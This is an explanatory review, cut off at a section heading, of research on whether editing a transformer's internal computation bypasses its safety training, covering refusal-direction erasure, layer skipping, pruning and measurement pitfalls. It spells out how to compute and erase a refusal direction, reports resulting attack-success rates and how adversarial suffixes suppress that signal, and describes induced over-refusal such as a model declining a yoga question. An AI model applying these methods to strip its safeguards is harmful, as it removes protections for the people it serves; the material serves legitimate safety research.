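# Can Changing a Transformer's Internal Computation Bypass Its Safety Training? The Mechanistic Evidence

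## How safety training produces refusals, and how its location is tested

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that release such models as assistants train them further to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Refusal here means the model's own learned decision to decline. It depends on the same weights, the numbers stored in the model, that let it write a poem or fix a program. To test how firmly refusal is built into the weights, researchers keep the request the same and change the model's computation. They erase part of its internal state, skip some layers or delete some weights, and then check whether it still refuses. How much such a test can show depends on how the computation normally runs.

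### From prompt to text

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often thirty or more. Each layer reads from a token's vector and adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream.

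A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. At the word "process" in "how do I kill a Python process", attention brings in "kill" and "Python" from earlier in the sentence, and so makes it possible to tell a programming question from a violent one. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network), works on each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing model internals, compare it to a memory in which certain patterns in the vector trigger stored content that the MLP then writes back. If $x^{l}$ is the state entering layer $l$, their update rule is

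$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \mathrm{Attn}(x^{l}) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x^{l} + \mathrm{Attn}(x^{l})\big)$$

with a rescaling step left out for simplicity. After the last layer, a final readout matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again for the next one. A refusal comes out in exactly this way, one token at a time.

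A model can lose a layer and keep working because the rule adds each layer's output to the existing state. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the rule out over all layers to show that the state at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. Skipping layer $s$ means setting $x^{s+1} = x^{s}$. The next layer still receives a vector of the right length and in the usual format, with one contribution missing. Skipping also changes the sum indirectly, because every later layer reads a slightly different input and so adds something slightly different. If the missing contribution was small compared with the rest of the sum, both effects stay small.

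Language models often still work after their layers are altered. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, older models. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy with no retraining. The exception was the first layer, without which the models' predictions spread almost at random over the vocabulary. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections lead training to build many short, overlapping paths through the network, so that no single path is essential.

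The effect of removing a layer varies widely around the average, however. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed layers one at a time from Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer open model, and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Removing layer 17 raised perplexity by 2.5 percent, and removing layer 6 raised it by 73.9 percent. Even a small loss doesn't mean that a layer's neighbours do the same job. When *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) replaced the middle layers of Llama 2 7B with copies of the centre one, performance fell much faster than when the same layers were skipped. Skipping layers leaves the sum of contributions incomplete, while repeating one layer's contribution pushes that sum to values outside what the later layers were trained on.

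*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) concludes from layer-skipping experiments that the first half of the layers gathers information and builds on earlier results, while the second half mostly refines a prediction already under way. Skipping early layers might therefore impair a model's ability to interpret a request, while skipping late layers might change only the wording of its response. This has yet to be tested by measuring refusal directly.

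### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, the long first phase of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It doesn't make refusal the normal reply to a harmful request, so developers add that afterwards. In supervised instruction tuning, they pair requests with good replies, including refusals, and adjust the weights to make those replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training favours the answers that the second model scores highly. Constitutional AI uses AI-generated feedback to teach harmlessness, and direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model. *Mask2Shield* (2026) and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) both describe this family of methods as the common way to train a model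 to refuse.

These safety training methods all grade the model's text, which in ordinary use comes from the complete model with every layer running as designed. They do not specify where in the network the change should go. A developer can therefore know that a model refuses without knowing which parts produce the refusal, or whether the model would still refuse without some of them.

To refuse a harmful request, a model must represent the request as harmful (harm recognition), and later computation must turn that information into a refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a different direction in the residual stream for each. Pushing the internal state along either direction could make a model refuse harmless instructions, but on a specially built prompting task the two pushes had opposite effects, which would not be expected if the two directions encoded the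 same signal. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction was also much less effective at producing refusals than the refusal direction. A modified model that stops refusing may therefore have lost its recognition of harm, or it may recognise harm as well as before but fail to act on it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates cannot distinguish these cases, even though the first calls for better safety data and the second for a fix to the later step. The paper also tried to distinguish them with a probe, but the result did not meet its standard of evidence, and the paper reports only behaviour.

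A safety filter is any mechanism that blocks harmful output, and learned refusal is one kind. Many commercial services add another, a separate classifier that checks the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and stops the exchange if it detects forbidden content. Skipping a layer in the main model does not affect that classifier. An experiment on a downloaded model measures only learned refusal, so its result does not translate directly into the chance that harmful text would reach a customer of a filtered service. The result applies fairly well to someone who runs the downloaded model at home, where there is no external filter unless that person installs one.

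### What changes, and four meanings of "local"

A token's computation path is the sequence of layers and components that its state passes through during a run. Experiments interfere with this path in three ways. Some change the state itself, for instance by subtracting the part that lies along a chosen direction. Others change which layers run, by skipping or repeating some or by producing the answer from a layer before the last. In a recurrent-depth model, which applies one block of weights repeatedly, the equivalent is to run fewer loops. A third group removes or alters attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention), single neurons in an MLP or sets of weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, this group also includes changing which few of the many parallel sub-networks handle a token. Ablation means removing a component or direction during a run to see what depends on it.

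Papers of all three kinds often conclude that safety is "local", "sparse" or "shallow", but these words can refer to different claims. One is that refusal depends on a few directions in the residual stream. Others are that it depends mostly on a few layers, or on a small fraction of the weights. A fourth is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of the reply, and the rest follows from them because each new token becomes input for the next. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) relies on earlier evidence for this last claim when it attributes a gain in safety to changes in the likelihood of the opening tokens.

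Because each layer adds to a running sum, one of these claims can be true without another. Suppose thirty layers each add a small amount along the same direction. Erasing that direction would abolish refusal, but skipping any one layer would remove only a thirtieth of the signal, so a search for "the safety layer" would find nothing. If one layer instead wrote the decision to refuse across many directions, skipping that layer would greatly weaken refusal, while erasing any one direction would have little effect. The critical weights could be few but scattered across every layer. The whole network might also take part in a choice that becomes visible in just the first two words of the answer.

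The different senses of location can overlap in practice. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained models to keep refusing while they removed safety-critical neurons. The resulting models also held up better when they erased the refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ. Spreading refusal over more neurons apparently also made it less dependent on one direction, but it took a separate test to show this. *Localizing Safety Alignment* criticizes the literature for paying less attention to which weights carry refusal from a safety-trained model into its untrained counterpart than to directions and layers.

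### What a test can show

A probe is the easiest way to look for refusal inside a model. A researcher records the model's internal states for many prompts, labels each prompt harmful or harmless, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from the state. If the classifier predicts well on new prompts, the states contain information that tracks the label. Barez and colleagues stress that this shows little. The classifier may have picked up something that merely correlates with harmfulness, such as vocabulary. Even if the states do contain information about harm, later layers may not use it. One partial safeguard is to fit the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels. If that probe does nearly as well, the original probe's success reflects the flexibility of the classifier.

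*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows that a probe's accuracy does not establish how strongly its direction affects behaviour. The paper studies factual questions that a model may answer or decline, not harmful requests. Refitting a probe at a slightly different point in the computation gave a direction that separated the cases as accurately as the original, but pushing the model's internal state along the new direction had only half the effect on behaviour.

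An intervention changes a model's internal state, or the components that compute it, and measures the effect on the output, so it can support a causal claim. Showing that a component is necessary and showing that it is sufficient take separate evidence. A component is necessary for refusal if removing it makes the model refuse less. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of the behaviour remaining after ablation to the original behaviour. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests before ablation and 18 after, the score is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. A component is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything else has been replaced with neutral values. This test is hard to pass, and according to the survey a set of components is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Refusal experiments often use a less demanding test, in which the researcher adds a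 direction to the state for a harmless request and the model refuses it. This shows that the direction can trigger a refusal when the rest of the model still works, but not that it could do so alone or that no other direction could do the same.

Negative results need even more careful interpretation. If a researcher removes an attention head and the model still refuses, the head may have had no role in the refusal, or other components may have taken over its function, which is called compensation or self-repair.

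Any large enough disturbance will change a model's behaviour somehow, so a drop in refusal means little unless it is compared with the effect of an arbitrary disturbance of the same size. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how two small open models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, compares each change along the refusal direction with a change of equal size along a random direction. It also generates the unmodified models' answers a second time under identical settings. This matters because the test set deliberately includes every message that the model had refused once. Where the output involves chance, the model would answer some of those messages on a second try without any intervention, and a careless analysis would attribute the difference to the intervention.

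A random direction is a fairer control for adding a vector than for erasing a direction. When added, a random vector of the same length changes the model's state by the same amount. But in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of the state's squared length, so erasing it removes almost nothing, whereas the refusal direction may hold much more. A more demanding control would erase a direction that holds as much as the refusal direction but belongs to an unrelated behaviour. A single random layer is also a poor control, because layers differ widely in how much removing them damages ordinary text. In Garcia's tests on Qwen3-8B, removing layer 10, the random control, raised perplexity by 6.6 percent, more than twice the increase from removing layer 17 and less than a tenth of the increase from removing layer 6. A fairer control would be a removal that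 does similar damage to ordinary text.

### How refusal measurements go wrong

The oldest way to count refusals is to search the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". This is fast but unreliable. A model may apologize and then give the requested help, or it may decline in words that are not on the list. The worst errors occur with damaged models. A model with too many layers removed may print the same word two hundred times, and because that reply contains no refusal phrase, the search counts it as an answered request. This makes the broken model look dangerous in the results.

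For this reason, a study needs to report several measures together. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that receive real help, which someone has to judge from the content of the reply. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. The invented figures below describe four models that no single column can fully distinguish.

| Model | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Ordinary ability |
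|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90% | 5% | 85 points | 8% | normal |
| Refuses nearly everything | 92% | 88% | 4 points | 5% | normal when it answers |
| Has lost refusal | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 80% | normal |
| Prints broken text | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% | gone |

Only the third row describes a model whose safety training has failed while the rest of it still works. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* is named for the case in the second row. This case matters in practice because changing a model's weights can make it refuse more often. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, one form of pruning (deleting weights) raised the refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 55.7 to 93.2 percent. The paper attributes the rise to the model becoming safer while keeping its language comprehension intact. However, the refusal rate alone would be the same if the pruned model had also started refusing harmless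 requests, such as those for recipes.

General damage is the hardest of these problems to rule out because it depends on details unrelated to safety. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) skipped eight layers of LLaDA-8B, a model that drafts a whole passage and refines it in steps. The model kept 94 percent of its score on school mathematics when no two skipped layers were adjacent, but 40 percent when adjacent layers could be skipped. If refusals had fallen by half in the second case, we could not have concluded that safety was especially fragile.

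A single benchmark may not reveal the damage either. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) tested Llama 2 7B running about two-thirds of its layers. The model's score fell from 78.6 to 45.8 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, but rose from 38.8 to 46.9 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The damaged model had probably become worse at recalling the misconceptions, not more honest. A safety score can likewise improve without the model becoming safer.

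A fluent reply that does not refuse may still give no real help. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suppressed refusals on factual questions that the model got wrong, but the model still answered at most 10 percent of them correctly, so removing the refusal did not supply the missing knowledge. Replies are often judged by another language model, which makes errors of its own. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, finds that safety results vary with the judge, the number of attempts allowed and the rest of the protocol. A harmful compliance rate of 30 percent in one paper may therefore not be comparable with 30 percent in another, and it is usually safer to compare the rates before and after a change within a single study.

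### Who can change the computation path

Anyone who has a model's weights, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can run the model however they like. They can also retrain it, which can weaken refusal even if they don't know where in the model refusal is located. For a determined misuser, these interventions are therefore one more way to get around refusal, in addition to several that already exist.

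Providers who serve models to the public may change the computation path for reasons unrelated to refusal, since every layer adds time and expense to every token. In Garcia's measurements, removing five of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers cut response time by 12.6 percent, but even the least harmful choice of five raised perplexity by 45.4 percent. Further training recovered roughly half of the loss from pruning. A provider who accepts this trade-off will normally check that the smaller model still writes and reasons well, but checking that it still refuses requires a separate test. Retraining adds another risk because, as *Mask2Shield* notes, fine-tuning on data that looks harmless may weaken safety.

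An ordinary customer who uses a model through an API, the interface by which programs send text to a provider and get text back, controls the prompt but cannot skip a layer or erase a direction. In a mixture-of-experts model, the wording of the prompt influences which experts run, but the customer cannot choose them directly. Most jailbreaks, the techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged.

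## Erasing one direction from the model's internal state

A refusal direction is a direction in the residual stream along which refused and answered requests differ. Changing the state along this direction changes whether the model refuses. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in all 13 open chat models they tested, which came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Later researchers have built on the experiment and disputed the claim that a single direction mediates refusal.

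### Finding the direction and erasing it

The search starts with two sets of 128 instructions, one harmful and one harmless. The model reads each instruction, and the researchers record its residual stream at a chosen layer, after the instruction has ended and before the reply begins. They average the states in each set and subtract one average from the other, a calculation known as difference-in-means:

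$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p)$$

Here $H$ is the harmful set, $S$ is the harmless set and $x(p)$ is the recorded state for prompt $p$. Dividing $r$ by its own length gives $\hat{r}$, which has length 1 and keeps only the direction. To erase that direction from a state $x$, the researchers subtract the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x)$$

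The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is a single number, the distance the state extends along the direction. A real state has thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful average is (7, 9) and the harmless average is (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). A state of (5, 2) extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 along it. Subtracting 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or (2.76, 3.68), leaves (2.24, −1.68), which has no component along $\hat{r}$. The same operation turns both averages into (0.16, −0.12), so a later layer that relied only on the gap between them could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

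The method erases the direction at every layer and token position, so no layer can write it back for a later one to read. This makes erasure a much stronger intervention than skipping a layer, but it also means that a successful erasure does not show which layers produced the signal.

Like a probe, the subtraction can pick up differences in topic or vocabulary that don't affect refusal. It also gives a different vector for each layer and position. Arditi and colleagues chose among these vectors by testing each one on a separate set of prompts. Erasing the vector had to reduce refusal, adding it had to cause refusal, and erasing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. They ruled out the final layers because erasing a direction found there might only block the word that usually opens a refusal, such as "I". Since they chose the vector for its effect, the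 evidence comes from requests they did not use in the selection.

### What erasing and adding did

The main test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Erasing the direction lowered refusal rates, and a separate classifier rated many of the replies unsafe. For the reverse test, the researchers added $r$ at one layer while the models read 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these instructions, which they normally answer. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

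Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their evidence for necessity is good, but their evidence for sufficiency meets only the less demanding standard, because the rest of the network was running as usual.

General damage does not explain the loss of refusal. The researchers built the same erasure permanently into the weights and ran the edited models on standard benchmarks. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, against 79.9 before the edit. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 90.8 against 91.2. Across the 13 models, the average loss was below 1 percent, excluding TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Qwen 7B was the worst exception, falling from 48.1 to 41.8 in mathematics.

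Subtracting $r$ at one layer suppressed refusal about as well as erasing the direction everywhere, but it did more harm to ordinary text. When Llama 3 8B predicted its own ordinary answers, its loss (a measure of prediction error) rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under erasure and to 0.441 under subtraction. The toy example shows why, since subtracting (3, 4) moves both averages. The harmful average moves to (4, 5), where harmless requests normally lie, but the harmless average moves to (1, 1), which may be unlike any state the later layers have processed.

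TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark covers conspiracies and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse. One question assumes that the government is lying about alien spacecraft. The unmodified Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version offered reasons for a cover-up. The erased direction therefore seems to contribute to behaviour other than declining requests, such as contradicting a user who is wrong.

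The study scored refusals by searching for stock refusal phrases and scored harmful content with the classifier, and the two measures sometimes disagreed. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B explained that the Earth is round instead of refusing. An edited Qwen 72B opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful help.

Adversarial suffixes provide some evidence that the refusal direction plays a part in how a model normally works, beyond giving researchers a way to control it. An adversarial suffix is a string of near-nonsense that makes a model answer a harmful request when a user appends it. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests normally produced a strong signal along the refusal direction. An adversarial suffix reduced that signal to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. With the adversarial suffix, the eight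 attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix in one model, but their result shows that a change in the prompt can suppress the same signal that they had erased by editing the model's internal state.

### The system prompt in Llama 2

Some edited models were more compliant than others. A classifier judged their replies to 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. Attack success, the share of replies judged to have got past refusal, depended heavily on the system prompt, which is the text a developer places before a conversation to instruct the model.

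| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt explicitly instructs the model to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's does little more than describe the model as a helpful assistant. This difference in wording cannot be the whole explanation. Arditi and colleagues first suspected, roughly, that the edit removed Llama 2's own tendency to refuse but left it able to follow instructions, including an instruction to be safe. They tested this by giving Llama 2's system prompt to the edited Qwen models. Attack success fell only slightly, from 79.2 to 75.5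 percent in the 7B model and from 84.3 to 78.0 percent in the 14B model.

They then tried 12 system prompts on the edited 7B models. Attack success averaged 30.0 percent on Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7 percent on Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. They therefore suggested that Llama 2 responds more strongly to system-level instructions in general, especially on safety. However, all ten prompts that contained text mentioned safety or ethics. An unrelated prompt, such as one asking for short sentences, would have helped show whether Llama 2 was following the safety instruction or becoming more cautious whenever it had a system prompt.

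The edited Llama 2 7B could not represent the erased direction at any layer, yet with its default system prompt it still gave no successful harmful answer to about three-quarters of the requests. Whatever prevented those answers must have affected the output without using the erased direction. The remaining resistance offers little protection against someone who has the weights, because they can leave out the system prompt.

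### More than one direction

Averaging can find only one direction per layer and position, so it is poorly suited to showing that there are no others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from random vectors and optimised them so that adding more of a vector made refusal more likely, and erasing it stopped refusals without changing answers to harmless requests. They applied the method to models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

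Erasing the directions they found this way had smaller side effects. Erasing the difference-in-means direction cut Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while erasing the optimised one cut it to 56.7. Across seven models, the loss was 40 percent smaller on average. Part of the loss that Arditi and colleagues saw therefore probably came from unrelated information in their vector. But some loss remained in every model, so models may use some of the same mechanisms to handle false premises and to refuse requests.

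Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They searched for perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every mixture of them with non-negative weights worked too:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This region is a cone. With two vectors, it is a quarter of a plane, like the region between north and east on a map. The weights cannot be negative because negative weights would push against refusal. The researchers sampled and tested 256 directions from each cone, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models. The least effective directions became weaker as dimensions were added, particularly in small models, and Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from more than four dimensions.

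A five-dimensional cone may still reflect a single mechanism. Five perpendicular vectors can all overlap with one underlying direction, each with a cosine of about 0.45 (a cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular). Erasing any of them would then weaken the same signal. To rule this out, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Yet when they erased one of the two directions, the signal along the other also shrank in later layers, because the computation between layers connected them.

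They therefore set a stricter standard, which they call representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ pass if erasing either one leaves the other equally present in the state at every layer:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{erase}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{erase}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

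Here $\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{erase}(\mu)}$ is the state at layer $l$ when the researchers erase $\mu$ throughout the run. In practice, they trained the directions to meet this condition as closely as possible. Several directions passed and still reduced refusal far more than random vectors did, although each new one had less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together suppressed refusal better than erasing the difference-in-means direction. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement, so those directions were probably versions of the same signal.

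This is good evidence that the refusal direction is not unique, but the new directions were all optimised to reproduce the effect of the old one. The optimisation needed examples of what a model without refusal would write, and the researchers made them by erasing the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Optimisation might also find directions that the model never normally uses. To check this, they searched for prompt suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions. The suffixes got past refusal 36 percent of the time, about as often as erasing that direction did, so the prompt can affect at least that direction.

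### Different reasons for refusing

Models decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as lacking information, being unable to see an attached picture or not having the body needed to go for a walk. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) divided refusals into 11 categories and computed a direction for each one in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals based on safety and content formed one group, and those based on missing information or abilities formed another.

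Two directions at such angles can share a large component. For example, if each is the sum of a common part and a separate part of equal length, and all three parts are perpendicular to one another, the cosine between the directions is 0.5.

When the researchers added the directions, their effects were hard to tell apart. The test set held 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse, and was balanced so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of each kind. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92 percent on the prompts the model should refuse and at least 93 percent on the benign ones, and the gap between the two rates was always close to zero. Any two vectors strong enough to make a model refuse everything will look alike at that strength, so these results alone don't establish that the directions act as one shared control knob, as Joad and colleagues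 describe them. In their more informative tests at lower strengths, most of the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually, although refusals of harmful and benign prompts still rose together. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect even at the strength chosen for the main comparison.

Erasing the directions revealed larger differences. On a common pool of refused prompts, erasing the general safety direction turned only 1.8 percent of Gemma's refusals into non-refusals, 14.1 percent of Llama 3's and 12.5 percent of Qwen's. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81.1, 69.5 and 87.1 percent. Joad and colleagues also say that erasing the safety direction caused safety refusals to collapse, while refusal rates stayed at roughly 30 to 50 percent on categories unrelated to safety. These results seem to conflict, perhaps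 because the pools contained different prompts. The mixed direction is the more striking finding because it shows that a single vector can suppress most kinds of refusal if researchers average over enough kinds to find it.

To look for what the category directions shared, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Some features were active across most categories of refusal, while many others were specific to one or two. Adding a blend of ten refusal features reproduced the general rise in refusals, and random features had a much weaker effect. The category directions differed most visibly in the wording of the refusals they caused. Some made the model stress that it is not human, and others made it express confusion or warn about the law.

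Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this change of wording in Gemma 2 9B. They compared requests for harmful content with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. The directions for these two kinds of request were about 75 degrees apart. Removing the features aligned with the harmful-content direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 percent and left refusals of self-referential questions at 100 percent. Removing the features aligned with the self-referential direction lowered refusals of self-referential questions from 100 to 35 percent and left refusals of harmful requests at 95 percent.

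The 35 percent figure overstates how much more the model disclosed. Many formal refusals had become evasions, which the word-based count missed. A language-model judge found no clear increase in disclosure, with its score rising by only 0.20 on a five-point scale and a confidence interval that included zero.

To test the effect on wording, Khindkar and Povarova added a harmful-content direction while the model read questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80 percent of them, but its use of words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size produced between 1.13 and 2.16. The reverse experiment had a far smaller effect. So a direction found by comparing harmful with harmless requests influences the vocabulary of a refusal as well as the decision to refuse. The study used only ten prompts per category to fit the directions and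 ten to twenty for most of the tests. A linear classifier can perfectly separate any two sets this small in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so the evidence comes only from the interventions and not from how well the directions fit.

### Models that reason in writing

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this text can preserve a decision to refuse even after the internal state has changed. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the text and the internal state in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. The researchers pushed the model's internal state away from refusal and varied what happened to the written reasoning.

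The intervention reversed 39 percent of refusals when the researchers held the original chain of thought fixed, 70 percent when they removed it, and 94 percent when the model wrote new reasoning during the intervention. After they stopped the intervention and kept only the new reasoning, 48 percent of the effect remained. The original reasoning therefore partly protected refusal, and the text of the new reasoning preserved part of the intervention's effect.

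This makes the experiments on ordinary chat models harder to interpret. Researchers normally keep an intervention running while the model writes its whole reply, and every altered word becomes part of the input for the words that follow. A fall in refusal therefore combines the intervention's direct effect on the internal state with its indirect effect through the text. Yang and colleagues studied one model and used steering, so their percentages are not comparable with those for erasure, but their 48 percent result shows that the indirect effect can be large.

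### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues say they do not know what their direction represents. It might represent refusal, or something like "harm" or "danger", in which case erasing it would make the later layers process harmful requests as if they were harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers evidence that harmfulness and refusal are different signals, strongest at different places in the prompt.

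A chat program adds fixed markers after the user's text to show that the model's turn has come. The study compared the state at the last word of the instruction with the state at the last of these markers. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request. The study sorted requests by whether they were harmful and by whether the model refused them, and computed one average for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless ones. It then checked which average the model's mistakes lay closer to:

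$$s(h) = \cos\big(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}\big)$$

A positive score means state $h$ is closer to the average for refused harmful requests. Only the model's mistakes can distinguish the two explanations, because in every other case the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

| Request | State at the end of the instruction | State after the closing markers |
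|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

The states group mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but mainly by whether the model will refuse by the last marker. This pattern held on average in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. Leaving out the closing markers also reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests, from 96.0 to 58.9 percent in Llama 3 and by smaller amounts in the other two models. One explanation, proposed in the study, is that the refusal signal may not form until the model reads the markers. The unfamiliar format may instead have disrupted the model more generally.

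For its causal test, the study took a harmless instruction, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, and added "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model normally answers "No". Pushing it towards refusal should also favour "No", whereas pushing it towards seeing harm should favour "Yes". Pushing along the harmfulness direction did produce affirmative replies, and pushing along the refusal direction still produced "No".

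The same study found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. At catching harmful requests disguised by various jailbreaks, a detector built on that signal matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically for this task. A model that gives harmful help may therefore still contain usable information that the request was harmful.

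This suggests that the direction found by Arditi and colleagues is mostly a refusal signal, since they took it from the closing markers. But the model refused their harmful examples and answered their harmless ones, so the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal. The yoga refusal, which mentions danger, is compatible with either reading. Adding the direction could have made the model represent the request as harmful, or it could have made the model start to refuse and then write the kind of reason that usually follows.

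### What "mediated by one direction" means

To say that a direction mediates refusal means that a harmful request changes the model's state along that direction, and that this change causes the model to refuse. The evidence from the 13 models supports the existence of at least one such direction in each. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find the direction. The independent directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 are strong evidence against there being only one, though the paper's title is easy to read that way.

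Several mechanisms can also contribute to one direction, each with its own inputs and perhaps another route to the output. This would explain why erasing one direction suppresses so many refusals while the edited Llama 2 still responds to a safety instruction. It would also explain why shifting the internal state along the same direction affects refusals with different causes and wording.

The phrase also does not identify a layer, a set of weights or a permanent weakness. Some later experiments erase a separate direction at each layer, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that training can make refusal less dependent on any one direction. How far the result extends to the largest current systems is unknown. Arditi and colleagues warn that it may not hold for proprietary or larger models, and Joad and colleagues make no claim beyond models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

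## Reading from an earlier layer

Because the residual stream has the same length at every layer, a researcher can take the state from an intermediate layer and use it where the network would normally use the final one. Two groups have tested how this affects refusal. One took the first token of a language model's reply from an intermediate layer. The other replaced the usual image features in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, with features from an earlier layer. Both reported more answers to harmful requests, but some of the increase depends on how they counted.

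### Decoding from an intermediate state

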